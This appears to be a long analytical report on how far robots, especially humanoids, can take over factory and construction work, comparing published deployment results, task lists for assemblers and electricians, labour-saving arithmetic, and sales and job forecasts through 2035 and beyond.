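Labour hours per square metre would let readers compare All3 with a conventional builder, but robot makers rarely publish such measures. The table below lists what makers, customers and reporters have published about 15 uses of robots. "Unpublished" means that whoever reported the result did not give the figure. "Partly structured" describes a workplace that a company has arranged to some extent, such as a mine that restricts who may use its roads.

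| Robot and task | Setting | Speed against a person | Success rate | Human help | Figures from | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arms: welding car bodies | Structured | Unpublished | Unpublished | Technicians monitor and repair; hours unpublished | IFR's robot counts | Grew; 5 million industrial robots of all types in 2025 |
| Figure 02 at BMW: loading sheet metal | Structured | Unpublished; job required 84 seconds | Unpublished; target over 99% | Unpublished; target none | Figure and BMW | Pilot ended in late 2025 |
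| Digit at GXO: moving totes | Structured | Unpublished | About 98% "while on-task" | Unpublished | Agility; GXO confirmed the tote total | Continued since 2024; two more sites planned |
| Digit at Schaeffler: carrying baskets of parts | Structured | Unpublished | Unpublished | One supervisor on site | Wall Street Journal | Continued; at least three robots |
| Xiaomi humanoids: fitting nuts | Structured | Kept to the line's 76 seconds | 98%, against 99% for people | People still intervened; rate unpublished | Xiaomi | Pilot, extended to other stations |
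| AgiBot G2: cutting screw threads | Structured | Up to 140% | Unpublished for this task | Unpublished | Xinhua | Trial |
| UBTech Walker S2: stacking boxes, quality control | Structured | 30–50% | Unpublished | A person changes its hand between tasks; other help unpublished | UBTech | Deliveries grew; work done unpublished |
| CATL humanoids: plugging in battery connectors | Structured | About 100% | 99% | Unpublished | CATL | In use; number of robots unpublished |
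| Figure 03: chores in 30 homes | Unstructured | Unpublished | 56% of whole jobs | A safety intervention counted as failure | Figure | Test only |
| SAM100: long brick walls | Partly structured | Four to ten masons per machine | Unpublished | Two masons and a labourer | Contractors and trade press | On sites since 2015, still rare |
| Hadrian: block walls | Partly structured | About equal per worker on a house | Unpublished | Crew of two or three | FBR | Stalled; no income from walls in the year to June 2026 |
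| Monumental: brick façades | Partly structured | About 60% per robot | Unpublished | Unpublished | Fakti | Growing; first US projects planned |
| Bedrock: bulk digging | Partly structured | "Approaching" an operator's; number unpublished | Unpublished | Remote help "rarely"; number unpublished | Bedrock | Growing; customers more than doubled since 2025 |
| Driverless mine trucks: hauling | Partly structured | Unpublished | Unpublished | Control-room staff; number unpublished | GlobalData's truck counts | Growing; China's fleet almost quadrupled in a year |
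| TyBot: tying steel bars | Partly structured | About three times, if a person takes ten seconds per tie | Unpublished | People place the steel and reload the wire | Its maker | Unpublished |

This comparison excludes Optimus, Atlas and All3's Mantis because nobody has published measurements of their work in a factory or on a building site. It also excludes factory-built housing, because the published figures describe whole houses rather than robots.

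Only two rows, Xiaomi's nut station and CATL's connectors, have both a speed and a success rate, and both companies were reporting on their own plants. Xiaomi's two figures come from tests four months apart. No row has a rate of interventions per hour. The closest figure is Xiaomi's report that nobody had to step in during eight hours at a different station.

### Features of lasting use

Every machine that stayed in use repeats one task. This fits McKinsey's view that where humanoids can work today depends on how complex the task is and how predictable the surroundings are. But Figure 02 and Hadrian also repeated one task and did not stay in use. New Market Pitch found that each humanoid at a customer's site did a single narrow job as of April 2026, so there are hardly any broader uses to compare with.

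Small errors also tend to matter little in the jobs where robots have lasted. A tote can land slightly crooked on a conveyor, and a load of ore can fall anywhere in the tip. Car-body welding needs more precision, which clamps provide. CATL's connector work is the main exception among humanoids. In Canada, Sanctuary AI's humanoid Phoenix also handled small parts for the car-parts maker Magna, but people mainly controlled it remotely.

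The more hours a machine works, the less each hour of its work costs, as with Digit. Hadrian's one binding contract for walls would keep it busy for only a small part of two years. Western humanoids with regular jobs worked four to ten hours a day with charging breaks, according to New Market Pitch, so none had reached the near-continuous use at which a rented robot costs least per hour.

Every documented humanoid in an American factory worked in a cage or a closed-off zone, whether its project succeeded or failed, so separation from people cannot explain why some projects lasted. New Market Pitch and McKinsey both think humanoids need safety approval to work without fences before they can spread. Welding arms and mine trucks spread widely while separated from people, so fences don't prevent growth in general, but they remove much of the advantage humanoids have over cheaper arms.

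At Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, Digit moves 25-pound (11-kilogram) baskets of bearing parts from a stamping press in two four-hour shifts a day. The person who used to do this moved to inspection, but an Agility contractor supervised the robot throughout, so the task still occupied one person. Schaeffler's continued use of Digit is also weaker evidence than GXO's, because Schaeffler had invested in Agility before serious pilot work began.

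### Where the human shape helped

Two arms seem to have helped more than legs, for example when Figure 03 sorts thin-walled parts at BMW. Legs are most clearly useful in the hazardous-site inspections that McKinsey described, but inspection is only a small part of manual work.

In the table, none of the machines that outpaced a person has legs. The G2 runs on wheels, TyBot hangs from a gantry and SAM100 rolls along a scaffold. This doesn't prove that legs slow a robot down, because those machines also had narrower jobs. No published result comes close to a fairer test, which would measure one humanoid's output over a month as it did several jobs in the same plant, including some that a wheeled machine could not reach.

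### Results that rest on makers' claims

All four success rates in the table come from the robot's maker or, at CATL, from the company using the robots. Even careful summaries can report a target as a result. New Market Pitch reports that Figure 02 achieved over 99 per cent accuracy at BMW, but that was Figure's target.

The apparent Chinese lead in speed and reliability may also partly reflect how closely reporters have looked at each country's companies. Fortune investigated Figure's claims about BMW, but New Market Pitch said it knew of no comparable scrutiny in English of UBTech or AgiBot. The growth in the number of industrial robots and mine trucks is better established because outsiders counted the machines, though the counts don't measure how much work each one does.

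### From tasks to jobs

A robot that matches a person at one task takes over only part of a job. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), an index by the AI company that makes Claude, robots can do about three-quarters of physical work in the United States. That work takes up 34 per cent of all working hours. Robots can do most of it only in limited settings, and they are cheaper than people for just 0.3 per cent of job tasks.

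Part of the gap between what robots can do and what they can do more cheaply than people comes from the work around each task. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the index, gives welding as an example. A robot can weld, but automating the welder's whole job, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots can compete on cost, because they can do 97 per cent of it.

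Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, measured something different. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and route planning, and had a language model score how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. They then calculated a score for each of 774 occupations:

exposure = Σ (*R* × *I* × *L*) ÷ Σ (*I* × *L*)

Here *R* is an ability's total relatedness to the 16 capabilities, *I* is the ability's importance in the occupation, *L* is the level of the ability the job requires, and the sums run over all the abilities. Pile-driver operators ranked first and sewing-machine operators second.

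The formula does not include how well robots perform. Sewing scores highly because it depends on dexterity, which robotics researchers are working on, even though the published results for Aitu's garment robots cover only one product and one fabric. Sartor and colleagues call their scores an upper bound because they leave out safety rules and the limits and cost of current machines. Going through individual jobs task by task helps show what robots do now.

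### A factory assembler

*Engine and Other Machine Assemblers*, a page in the US Department of Labor's occupational database, O*NET OnLine, lists 12 tasks for people who build engines and similar machines. The table sorts these tasks by what robots do in the cases above. "No robot" means that no robot in these cases does the task, although a specialised machine may do it in some plants.

| Status | Tasks | Closest evidence |
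|---|---|---|
| Robots or automated machines regularly do at least part | Positioning and aligning parts; drilling, tapping and cutting; smoothing surfaces; testing finished products; running metalworking machines | Arms and automated stations handle stiff, identical parts. People set up the machines and still do the sanding at Hyundai's Georgia plant |
| Mostly trials | Fastening parts and installing pipes and wiring; checking parts against drawings | Xiaomi's nuts and AgiBot's sorting of faulty tablets. CATL's connectors are further along |
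| No robot | Reading drawings and planning the assembly; setting clearances; meshing gears; repairing damaged parts; maintaining and lubricating parts | None |

The top group roughly matches what Epoch AI calls production deployment, meaning commercial use with proven economic value. Five of the 12 tasks fall into it. This count can't be converted into a share of working hours, because the database does not record how long each task takes and robots do only the easier part of several of these tasks.

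Team assemblers, a much larger group, have a more varied job. O*NET OnLine lists 11 tasks for them, of which four are planning, supervising or paperwork: reviewing work orders, assigning work, training colleagues and writing production reports. Others include sweeping up and maintaining equipment. Team assemblers also rotate through the stations in a process. If a robot takes over one of six equally busy stations, it does only part of each worker's job, but the team can manage with five people instead of six. An employer with many workers doing similar tasks can therefore cut jobs even when robots do only part of each one.

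### An electrician

An electrician often works alone or in a pair, so small time savings are harder to combine. O*NET OnLine's *Electricians* lists 21 tasks and scores the importance of each out of 100.

| Status | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robots regularly do part | 3 | Locating wiring from drawings (Dusty prints the positions); working from ladders (Jaibot drills ceiling holes); heavy work such as trenching (Built Robotics' excavators on open land) |
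| Trials only | 1 | Using a range of tools (Zinova's gripper holds power tools) |
| No robot: hands-on work | 11 | Pulling cable through conduit; connecting wires to circuit breakers; testing circuits; finding faults; replacing wiring |
| No robot: office, licensing and supervision | 6 | Planning layouts; estimating costs; training workers; keeping a licence current |

Software could help with several tasks in the last group, but it would not replace any manual work. Placing conduit and pulling cable ties with working from drawings as the most important task on the list, with a score of 91, and no robot in these cases does it. Ninety-three per cent of the electricians surveyed said their job was "not at all" automated.

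Two time studies give a better idea of the hours. Görsch, Seppänen and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Productivity*, fitted cameras to the helmets of 14 workers on four Finnish building projects. They classified about 80 hours of work by seven electricians:

| Activity | Share of electricians' time |
|---|---|
| Direct installation | 24.0% |
| Preparing the work within about five metres | 18.5% |
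| Handling material | 15.7% |
| Fetching, searching and walking | 12.9% |
| Discussion | 7.5% |
| Waiting and other non-work activity | 9.6% |
| Inspecting, measuring, cleaning and rework | 12.0% |

*Analyzing electrical installation labor productivity through work sampling* (Hajikazemi, Andersen and Langlo, 2017) reports a much higher figure for installation. Observers followed electricians on seven Norwegian building projects and one ship, and noted what each was doing every 60 seconds. Installation took 61.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 27.6 per cent on one nearly finished block of flats and 77.9 per cent on another project. The companies volunteered the projects, so they may have chosen well-run ones.

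Definitions may explain much of the difference. In the Finnish study, direct installation, preparation and material handling add up to 58.2 per cent, close to the Norwegian average. A robot would have to do all three to replace the work of installing, because someone has to cut the cable and lay it out before anyone can connect it.

The Finnish electricians also changed activity about once every 55 seconds and were interrupted during direct installation around 85 times a day. If handing a task to a robot took two minutes, the handover would last longer than the typical activity. Fetching, searching and walking are more promising tasks for robots, because a delivery robot could do some of this work without being able to do wiring. But a robot that removed all of it would save 12.9 per cent of the electricians' time.

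### The ceiling on labour savings

These shares limit how much labour robots can save. If robots take over 30 per cent of the hours in a job and people still do the rest at the same speed, labour per unit of output falls by at most 30 per cent. Output per worker rises to at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times its old level. Computer scientists use the same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program can run when only part of it is sped up.

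Tending the robots lowers the ceiling. If *s* is the share of hours that robots take over and *t* is the time people spend tending them for each hour of human work replaced, then

output per worker, compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* × (1 − *t*))

| Share of hours robots take over | No tending | 12 minutes of tending per hour replaced | 30 minutes per hour replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
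| 30% | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| 60% | 2.50 | 1.92 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 10.00 | 3.57 | 1.82 |

Tending matters most when robots do nearly all the work. If they do 90 per cent of it, half an hour of tending for each hour of labour replaced cuts a tenfold gain in output per worker to less than twofold. At Schaeffler, one supervisor watched a robot that had replaced one worker, so *t* was about 1 and output per worker did not rise.

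SAM100 did better. In the earlier example based on Reno and Purdue, the robot laid 60 per cent of the bricks, with three people doing work that would otherwise have taken ten. With *s* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.3, labour for laying falls by 42 per cent and output per worker rises to 1.72 times its previous level. By contrast, automating the excavator in a team of one operator and four truck drivers can raise output per worker by at most a quarter.

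The ceiling limits hours per unit of output, not employment. If lower costs bring in enough orders, an employer may hire more people, as the Spanish firms that adopted robots did.

### Redesigning work around robots

The strongest objection to this calculation is that current task lists describe work arranged around people. An employer can remove a task by changing the product or the workplace, so the share of hours open to robots may be much larger than a task list suggests.

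Changing the workplace or the product can make a job easier to automate. The ladders and heavy parts that make a welder's job so expensive to automate hardly matter in a car body shop, because the conveyor and clamps bring each panel to the robot. Hadrian uses adhesive instead of mortar, and the Next2OEM engineers automated most of the wire harness work in their demonstrator by redesigning the harness.

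Redesign can also fail. Tesla simplified the Model 3 to suit robots and still had to replace some of them with people. Hadrian's redesigned wall has not led to regular work. On one of the Finnish sites, design problems with modular bathrooms seem to have caused long interruptions for electricians. Long interruptions made up 19.1 per cent of their interruptions there, compared with at most 8.3 per cent on the other three sites. However, Görsch and colleagues filmed too few electricians to be sure of the cause.

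Robots don't automatically take over building work when it moves into a factory. In automated timber-panel plants, people still fit the cables and pipes. Electricians will mostly do the same work in the factory instead of on site, unless designers also replace loose cable with something stiffer or easier to plug in.

The objection is therefore much stronger for the assembler than for the electrician. A car maker can redesign a model every few years and control every station where people build it. An electrician repairing a house has to deal with whatever earlier builders put in the walls, and most existing houses will stand for decades. Anthropic also found that present-day robots can do little of the work in general repair jobs even in highly controlled environments, so a more controlled workplace alone would not be enough to automate those jobs.

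## Forecasts for humanoid robots and the skilled trades

Most published forecasts about robots and physical work are for humanoid sales. Fewer cover when a robot will be able to do a particular task, such as wiring a house, and fewer still cover how many jobs robots will replace. A sales forecast can be right even if expectations about tasks and jobs are wrong. In 2026, humanoid sales beat most early forecasts, but only a small share of the robots went to factories and warehouses.

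### Sales forecasts

Two banks, several market-research firms and one robot maker have published the forecasts in the table below. Morgan Stanley's come from The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026), and Bank of America's from Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026). Omdia's 2035 forecast comes from All About Industries (2026), and its others from *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024). The Agility forecast comes from Crowe. The rest come from IDC (2026), Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

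| Forecaster | Published | Robots covered | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | July 2024 | World | – | 38,000 | – |
| Omdia | Early 2026 | World | – | – | 2.6 million |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | World | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 10 million |
| IDC | April 2026 | World | – | Over 510,000 | – |
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | World | – | – | Over 700,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | China, sales to outside customers | 50,000 | 446,000 | – |
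| Counterpoint | August 2026 | World | Over 50,000 | – | – |
| Agility | September 2026 | Its own Digit 5 | – | 7,000 | Up to 25,000 |

The highest forecast for humanoid shipments in 2035 is 14 times the lowest, although the two were published within months of each other. Omdia counted about 13,300 shipments in 2025. From that base, shipments would have to grow by 49 per cent a year to reach Interact Analysis's 2035 figure, 69 per cent to reach Omdia's and 94 per cent to reach Bank of America's. There is no good way to choose between such growth rates ten years ahead.

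Bank of America gives reasons for expecting growth, such as cheaper parts, better AI and ageing workforces, but the public version of its report does not show how it got its numbers from them. Morgan Stanley relied partly on checks with parts suppliers and on new orders. Both banks also have a financial interest in the forecasts, because they earn money from trading shares and from companies that list on stock exchanges. When Morgan Stanley raised its forecast in June, it also raised its target price for Leaderdrive, a maker of robot gears, from 269 to 464 yuan. Market-research firms sell their reports to companies in the industry, and those companies may prefer high forecasts, though Interact Analysis's is fairly low.

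Agility published its plan in a filing for the merger that took it public, so it had a strong reason to be optimistic. It aims to deploy about 800 Digit 5s in 2027. If it reaches its target of up to 25 customer sites by the end of that year, it would average about 32 robots per site, compared with three at GXO's warehouse in Georgia. Its goal for 2035 is roughly the number of humanoids that all makers shipped in the first half of 2026.

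### Early forecasts and results

Several forecasts of humanoid robot shipments were far too low. In 2024 Omdia expected annual shipments to exceed 10,000 by 2027 and reach 38,000 in 2030. Shipments passed 10,000 in 2025, and Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Berg Insight, another research firm, forecast 16,000 for all of 2026, according to I-Connect007, but makers shipped about that many in the third quarter alone.

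Morgan Stanley first forecast shipments of 14,000 humanoids for 2026, then doubled that to 28,000 in January and raised it to 50,000 in June. All About Industries described the January forecast as global, but The Next Web and *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) make clear that it was for China. It therefore can't be compared directly with Counterpoint's count of 38,000 by the end of September, which covers the world. If China kept the 95 per cent share that IDC found for the first half of the year, its makers had shipped about 36,000 by then, so even the January forecast was probably too low.

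Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoid robot shipments in 2026 looks too high. To reach it, makers would have to ship about 52,000 robots in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. If they only match the third quarter, the total will be about 54,000, close to what Counterpoint and Morgan Stanley had come to expect by the summer. The bank's earlier forecast of 18,000 for 2025, reported in Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*, was more accurate. Published counts for that year range from about 13,300 (Omdia) to over 18,000 (IDC).

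These forecasts are also hard to check because firms' estimates differ by more than a third even for a year that is already over. This is partly because they define a humanoid or a shipment differently. Morgan Stanley leaves out prototypes and robots that a maker uses in its own plants, so it would count no sales even if Tesla had a million Optimus robots working in its factories.

### Buyers and uses

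Forecasters have done worse at predicting where the robots would be used. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (January 2026) forecast more than 100,000 cumulative installations by 2027, which seems likely. It also forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72 per cent of installations in 2027. But in the first half of 2026 manufacturing took only 13 per cent of shipments and warehousing and logistics 5 per cent, while entertainment, research and data collection took more than 60 per cent. To reach 72 per cent, the industrial share would have to quadruple within about a year.

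Many of the robots are also too small for factory work. Morgan Stanley estimated that half-size models, such as Unitree's G1, would make up about 70 per cent of China's shipments in 2026 (卜淑情, 2026, *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段！大摩大幅上调中国人形机器人出货预测*). The bank expected full-size robots to make up about half of shipments in 2027 and 70 per cent in 2028.

Sales can grow before the robots are useful. Morgan Stanley said that "development spending can drive hardware orders before widespread commercial adoption" (webindia123, *China's humanoid robot investment set to accelerate*, 2026). Interact Analysis found that only about 10 per cent of the humanoids produced by 2025 were in real operations, and attributed demand mainly to small deployments, subsidies and partnerships (Controls, Drives & Automation, *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035*, 2026).

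A Morgan Stanley survey suggests that potential buyers have become more demanding. The bank questioned 94 executives in Chinese manufacturing, industry and services, and 财联社's *摩根士丹利发布最新人形机器人调查* (2026) reported the results in November:

| Question | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Might adopt humanoids within three years | 62% | 64% |
| Satisfied with current humanoids, among potential adopters | 23% | 18% |
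| Think a humanoid must cost less than 100,000 yuan to be worthwhile | 53% | 72% |
| Make return on investment a priority | 64% | 80% |

The executives also expected to adopt humanoids about a year later, on average, than those surveyed in 2025. With 94 people surveyed, the change in the first row is too small to mean much, but the changes in price and return are larger. These companies would presumably buy the 446,000 robots that the same bank expects China to sell in 2030.

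Price may therefore hold back sales to factories. The 100,000-yuan limit is about $15,000. Morgan Stanley expects the average price of a Chinese humanoid to fall by 15 per cent in 2026, from $46,000 in 2025, and then rise by 5 per cent in 2027 and 2 per cent in 2028 as buyers move to larger models. That would put the average at about $42,000 in 2028, nearly three times what most of the executives consider worthwhile. Bank of America expects the components of a Chinese humanoid to cost a little under $17,000 by 2030, so a maker that charged $15,000 then might lose money on each robot.

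Some large customers prefer other types of robot to humanoids. State Grid, China's main electricity network operator, announced orders worth 6.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 卜淑情. The orders were for 5,000 four-legged robots, 3,000 two-armed robots and 500 humanoids.

Forecasts of when wider commercial use will begin differ by about five years. Wang Xingxing, the chairman of Unitree, expects a technical turning point in 2027 or 2028, but he has a commercial interest because his company sells humanoids. Morgan Stanley expects only small-scale use in selected tasks in 2027. Interact Analysis expects the commercial turning point in 2032.

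### Predictions about tasks

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do each of 39 tasks, including installing the electrical wiring in a new house. They published the results of the survey, the largest of its kind, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The typical researcher gave most of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, but expected wiring a house to take longer to reach even odds.

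In the survey, a task was "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could choose to build a system that would do it within a year. That standard is much easier to meet than building a robot that an electrical contractor would buy. The question was also about wiring a new house, where the walls are open and the plans are recent, so the forecast date is a poor guide to when robots could rewire an old one.

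The researchers' other answers give some reason to doubt their dates. They also expected solving long-standing open problems in mathematics to take far longer than ten years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that by August 2026 AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on such problems. The researchers may also have been too pessimistic about wiring, or the mistake may be specific to problems that an AI can solve by thinking and checking its own answers. A proof checker can test thousands of attempts in a day, but a robot that connects a wire badly may damage the house.

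Their answers also depended heavily on wording. They gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view about the later stages of automation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every year since. He expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He expected an affordable version no earlier than 2035, and dexterous robot hands on general sale between 2030 and 2040. Figure tested its robot on chores in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, which fits the first date fairly well, although the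 test covered handling toys and cloth, not climbing stairs.

Brooks's record deserves some weight because he chose the dates in advance, but a "no earlier than" date is easy to get right, since only an early success can disprove it. He also co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the debate over whether robots need legs.

There is no good recent forecast for the skilled trades. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a strong forecasting record, asked a panel about AI that could beat professionals, but the question covered only mainly non-physical occupations.

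### Predictions about jobs

In 2019 the consultancy Oxford Economics forecast that robots could displace 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030. That is about 4 per cent of the world's manufacturing workers. Lambert (2024) revisited the forecast in *AI and robots in 2025*, a post on the company's own site, and declared that the predicted revolution had arrived.

The forecast is hard to check because nobody counts displaced workers, and many of them find other jobs. The number of robots gives a rough idea of whether it is plausible. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in service in 2025, up from just under 2.5 million in 2018. If the total keeps growing by 9 per cent a year, it will reach about 7.7 million in 2030, a little over 5 million more than in 2018. For the forecast to come true, each additional robot would have to displace nearly four workers. That is slightly above Acemoglu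 and Restrepo's American estimate of 3.3. The study of Japan, however, found that robots raised employment.

Official projections for the skilled trades assume no robot breakthrough. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of electricians would grow by 9 per cent between 2024 and 2034, and employment of plumbers and pipefitters by 4 per cent. It expected about 81,000 openings a year for electricians and 44,000 for plumbers. Fewer than one in ten of the electricians' openings come from growth, and the rest come from people retiring or changing occupation.

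The bureau's economists begin with past trends in each industry and adjust for technologies whose effects they can already see. This method works well when change is gradual. It would miss a sudden improvement in robots, but it also keeps enthusiasm about products not yet on sale from distorting the projections.

Even limited help from robots could offset the projected growth. In the study of Finnish building sites, electricians spent 12.9 per cent of their time fetching, searching and walking. If a delivery robot saved all of that time and demand for electrical work still grew by 9 per cent, contractors would need about 5 per cent fewer electricians than in 2024. Few electricians would have to lose their jobs, because many times that number will leave the trade over ten years. The change would mostly affect young people looking for apprenticeships, as it did in German manufacturing.

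### Matching half the world's manual workers

Forecasts of millions of robots are easier to judge against the number of people who do physical work. Manufacturing employs roughly 500 million people worldwide. If construction employs another 250 million, about 7 per cent of the world's workers, and two-thirds of the people in both industries do hands-on work, that makes about 500 million manual workers. To match half of them, robots would have to do the work of 250 million people.

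The number of robots this would take depends on their speed and hours:

robots needed = workers matched × hours a person works per year ÷ (hours a robot works per year × relative speed)

The table assumes that a person works 2,000 hours a year.

| Hours each robot works per year | At human speed | At half human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | 250 million | 500 million |
| 6,000 (20 hours a day, 300 days) | 83 million | 167 million |

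UBTech's Walker S2 worked at 30 to 50 per cent of a person's speed on some tasks in early 2026, so 167 million is a reasonable figure for robots that improve modestly but run almost all day. At Omdia's forecast of 2.6 million a year, makers would need 64 years to build that many, even if none wore out. If each robot lasts five years, the working life that Agility assumes for Digit, constant output at that rate would sustain only 13 million. They would do the work of about 20 million people, or 4 per cent of the manual workers in the two industries.

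The result is very different if production keeps growing. The table below starts from 2.6 million robots in 2035 and counts only those less than five years old.

| Growth in output after 2035 | Year in which 167 million robots are in service |
|---|---|
| None | Never; the number levels off at 13 million |
| 20% a year | 2051 |
| 50% a year | 2043 |
| 100% a year | 2041 |

The growth rate matters more than the starting point. If output in 2035 were only 700,000, as Interact Analysis forecasts, growth of 50 per cent a year would reach the same total in 2047, just four years later. Keeping 167 million robots in service would then take about 33 million new ones a year, roughly a third as many as the motor vehicles the world builds annually.

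Cost might not be the obstacle. Interact Analysis's forecast of $15 billion in revenue from 700,000 robots implies a price of about $21,000 each. At that price, replacing 33 million robots a year would cost about $710 billion, or less than $3,000 a year for each worker whose labour they match, before electricity, repairs and supervision. This assumes that the robots can do the work, which is by far the hardest condition to meet, and that all of them go to factories and building sites. In early 2026, 18 per cent went to factories and warehouses. At that share, makers would have to build more than five times as many.

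Bank of America expects far faster growth, with 300 million humanoids in use by 2040 and 3 billion by 2060, 62 per cent of them in homes. Its annual sales forecasts up to 2035 add up to about 29 million. To reach 300 million by 2040, sales would then have to grow by 63 per cent a year for five years, to about 115 million in 2040, even if no robot ever wore out. Berg Insight forecasts 26 million for that year.

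### The argument that AI will speed up robotics

Some researchers think growth rates from ordinary industries are a poor guide. Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, calculates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The world economy, growing at about 3 per cent a year, takes more than 20 years to double. Binder's estimate assumes that AI first becomes able to do the cognitive work that people do.

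Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar developed a similar argument at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, in *The industrial explosion*. In Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, Davidson and a colleague divide the change into three phases:

1. **AI directs human workers.** People still do the physical work, but AI plans it, spots mistakes and tells them what to do.
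2. **Robots and factories build more robots and factories,** with no need for human labour.
3. **Manufacturing becomes atomically precise,** meaning that machines assemble products from individual atoms and molecules. This remains speculative.

The second phase is central to the argument. Suppose that building one robot, along with its share of the factory, mines and power supply, takes 3,000 hours of human work. A robot that runs 6,000 hours a year at half human speed does the equivalent of 3,000 hours of human work, so it could build a copy of itself in a year. A fleet of such robots would double every year as long as supplies of materials and energy kept up. Better designs would shorten the doubling time. Human workers cannot multiply this way, which is why adding robots to an economy could raise its growth rate and not just its output.

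Growth in the same example depends heavily on full automation. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work, or 300 hours per robot. Going from 100 million robots to 200 million would take 30 billion hours, or 15 million people working full time for a year. The next doubling would take 30 million people. Growth would slow as the supply of suitable workers ran out, just as human tending limits the gain from a robot on a production line.

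The first phase, in which AI directs human workers, needs no robots, so it could affect skilled trades sooner. It would increase the number of people able to do a job, whereas robots would reduce the number needed. For example, a novice wearing a camera and an earpiece might follow an AI's instructions to wire a room, with an electrician checking the result. That could ease a shortage of electricians, but it would also make their years of training less valuable and might lower their pay.

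Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar's article objected that its estimates were too cautious. One argued that the fastest-reproducing organisms don't set an upper limit on how fast machines could multiply, because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. Another, David Manheim, thought the article underestimated the gains from having AI direct workers if the best workers are many times better than the average one. Such a large gap seems more likely among engineers and site managers than among bricklayers, whose pace depends on their bodies.

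The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up robot production. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), superintelligent AI directs a rapid expansion of robot manufacturing in 2028. The project meant the scenario as a plausible story, so it is less useful as evidence than Binder's calculation, which others can check against industrial data.

The rapid gains of general language models on robot benchmarks support part of this argument. Morgan Stanley reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's average response time on XDOF's tests was also 33 per cent shorter than its predecessor's. The bank expects a milder version of the same feedback, in which better robots attract money for data and training, and wider use then produces more data.

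### The argument that physical limits will set the pace

Others expect hardware, data, safety approval and existing buildings to slow robots down regardless of progress in AI. Bank of America's forecast is high, but it lists six obstacles: uncertain returns, immature supply chains, unfinished safety standards, fragile machines, limited batteries, and AI that struggles with varied tasks. Morgan Stanley adds shortages of precision machining, equipment and skilled labour in the factories that make the robots.

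The supply of parts may limit humanoid production less than it seems to. Leaderdrive makes harmonic reducers, compact gears that let a small, fast motor move a joint slowly and with great force. According to 卜淑情, it could make 50,000 a month in early 2026 and planned to reach 100,000 to 120,000 a month by the end of the year. If each humanoid needs 20 reducers, building 2.6 million humanoids a year would take 52 million. Morgan Stanley assumes that Leaderdrive will keep a quarter of the market in the long term, so it would have to supply 13 million a year, about ten times its planned capacity. If it kept doubling its capacity every year, it could reach that level in three or four years, well before 2035, provided its customers placed the orders.

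Durability is harder to improve quickly. Wang Zhongyuan, who leads an AI research institute in Beijing, bought ten humanoids for his team, and five had broken within two months, according to All About Industries. The arms overheated so often that he bought fans to cool them. Running 1,000 robots at once logs 10,000 hours of work in ten hours, which can expose rare faults quickly but can't show what happens to a gear after five years of use. Testing whether a robot lasts 30,000 hours takes almost three and a half years, even if it never stops. Engineers can overload parts to wear them out sooner, but they have to guess how well these tests match ordinary work.

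Safety approval also takes time. AI could help write a standard or simulate a fall, but it cannot supply years of accident records from real workplaces.

Buildings change most slowly of all. American builders add about 1 per cent to the number of homes each year, so even if every new home from 2028 had wiring that a robot could install and repair, such homes would make up only about a tenth of the total in 2038. This would delay robots in repair work much more than in factories. A robot that could use its hands as well as an electrician would remove the problem, because it could work in old houses as they are. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about when robots will become that capable.

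### Signs to look for by 2028

The two arguments imply different results within about two years. The thresholds below are illustrative, except for the 500,000 shipments that Bank of America forecasts for 2028.

| By the end of 2028 | If AI speeds up robotics sharply | If physical limits set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped in the year | 500,000 or more | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Main buyers | Factories and warehouses, with repeat orders | Public venues, laboratories and state-backed projects |
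| Setting up a new factory task | Days, with few or no new demonstrations | Weeks or months |
| Whole chores in unfamiliar homes | Over 95% completed | Well above 2026's 56%, but still needing supervision |
| Making humanoids | Robots do most of the assembly in at least one plant | People do most of it |
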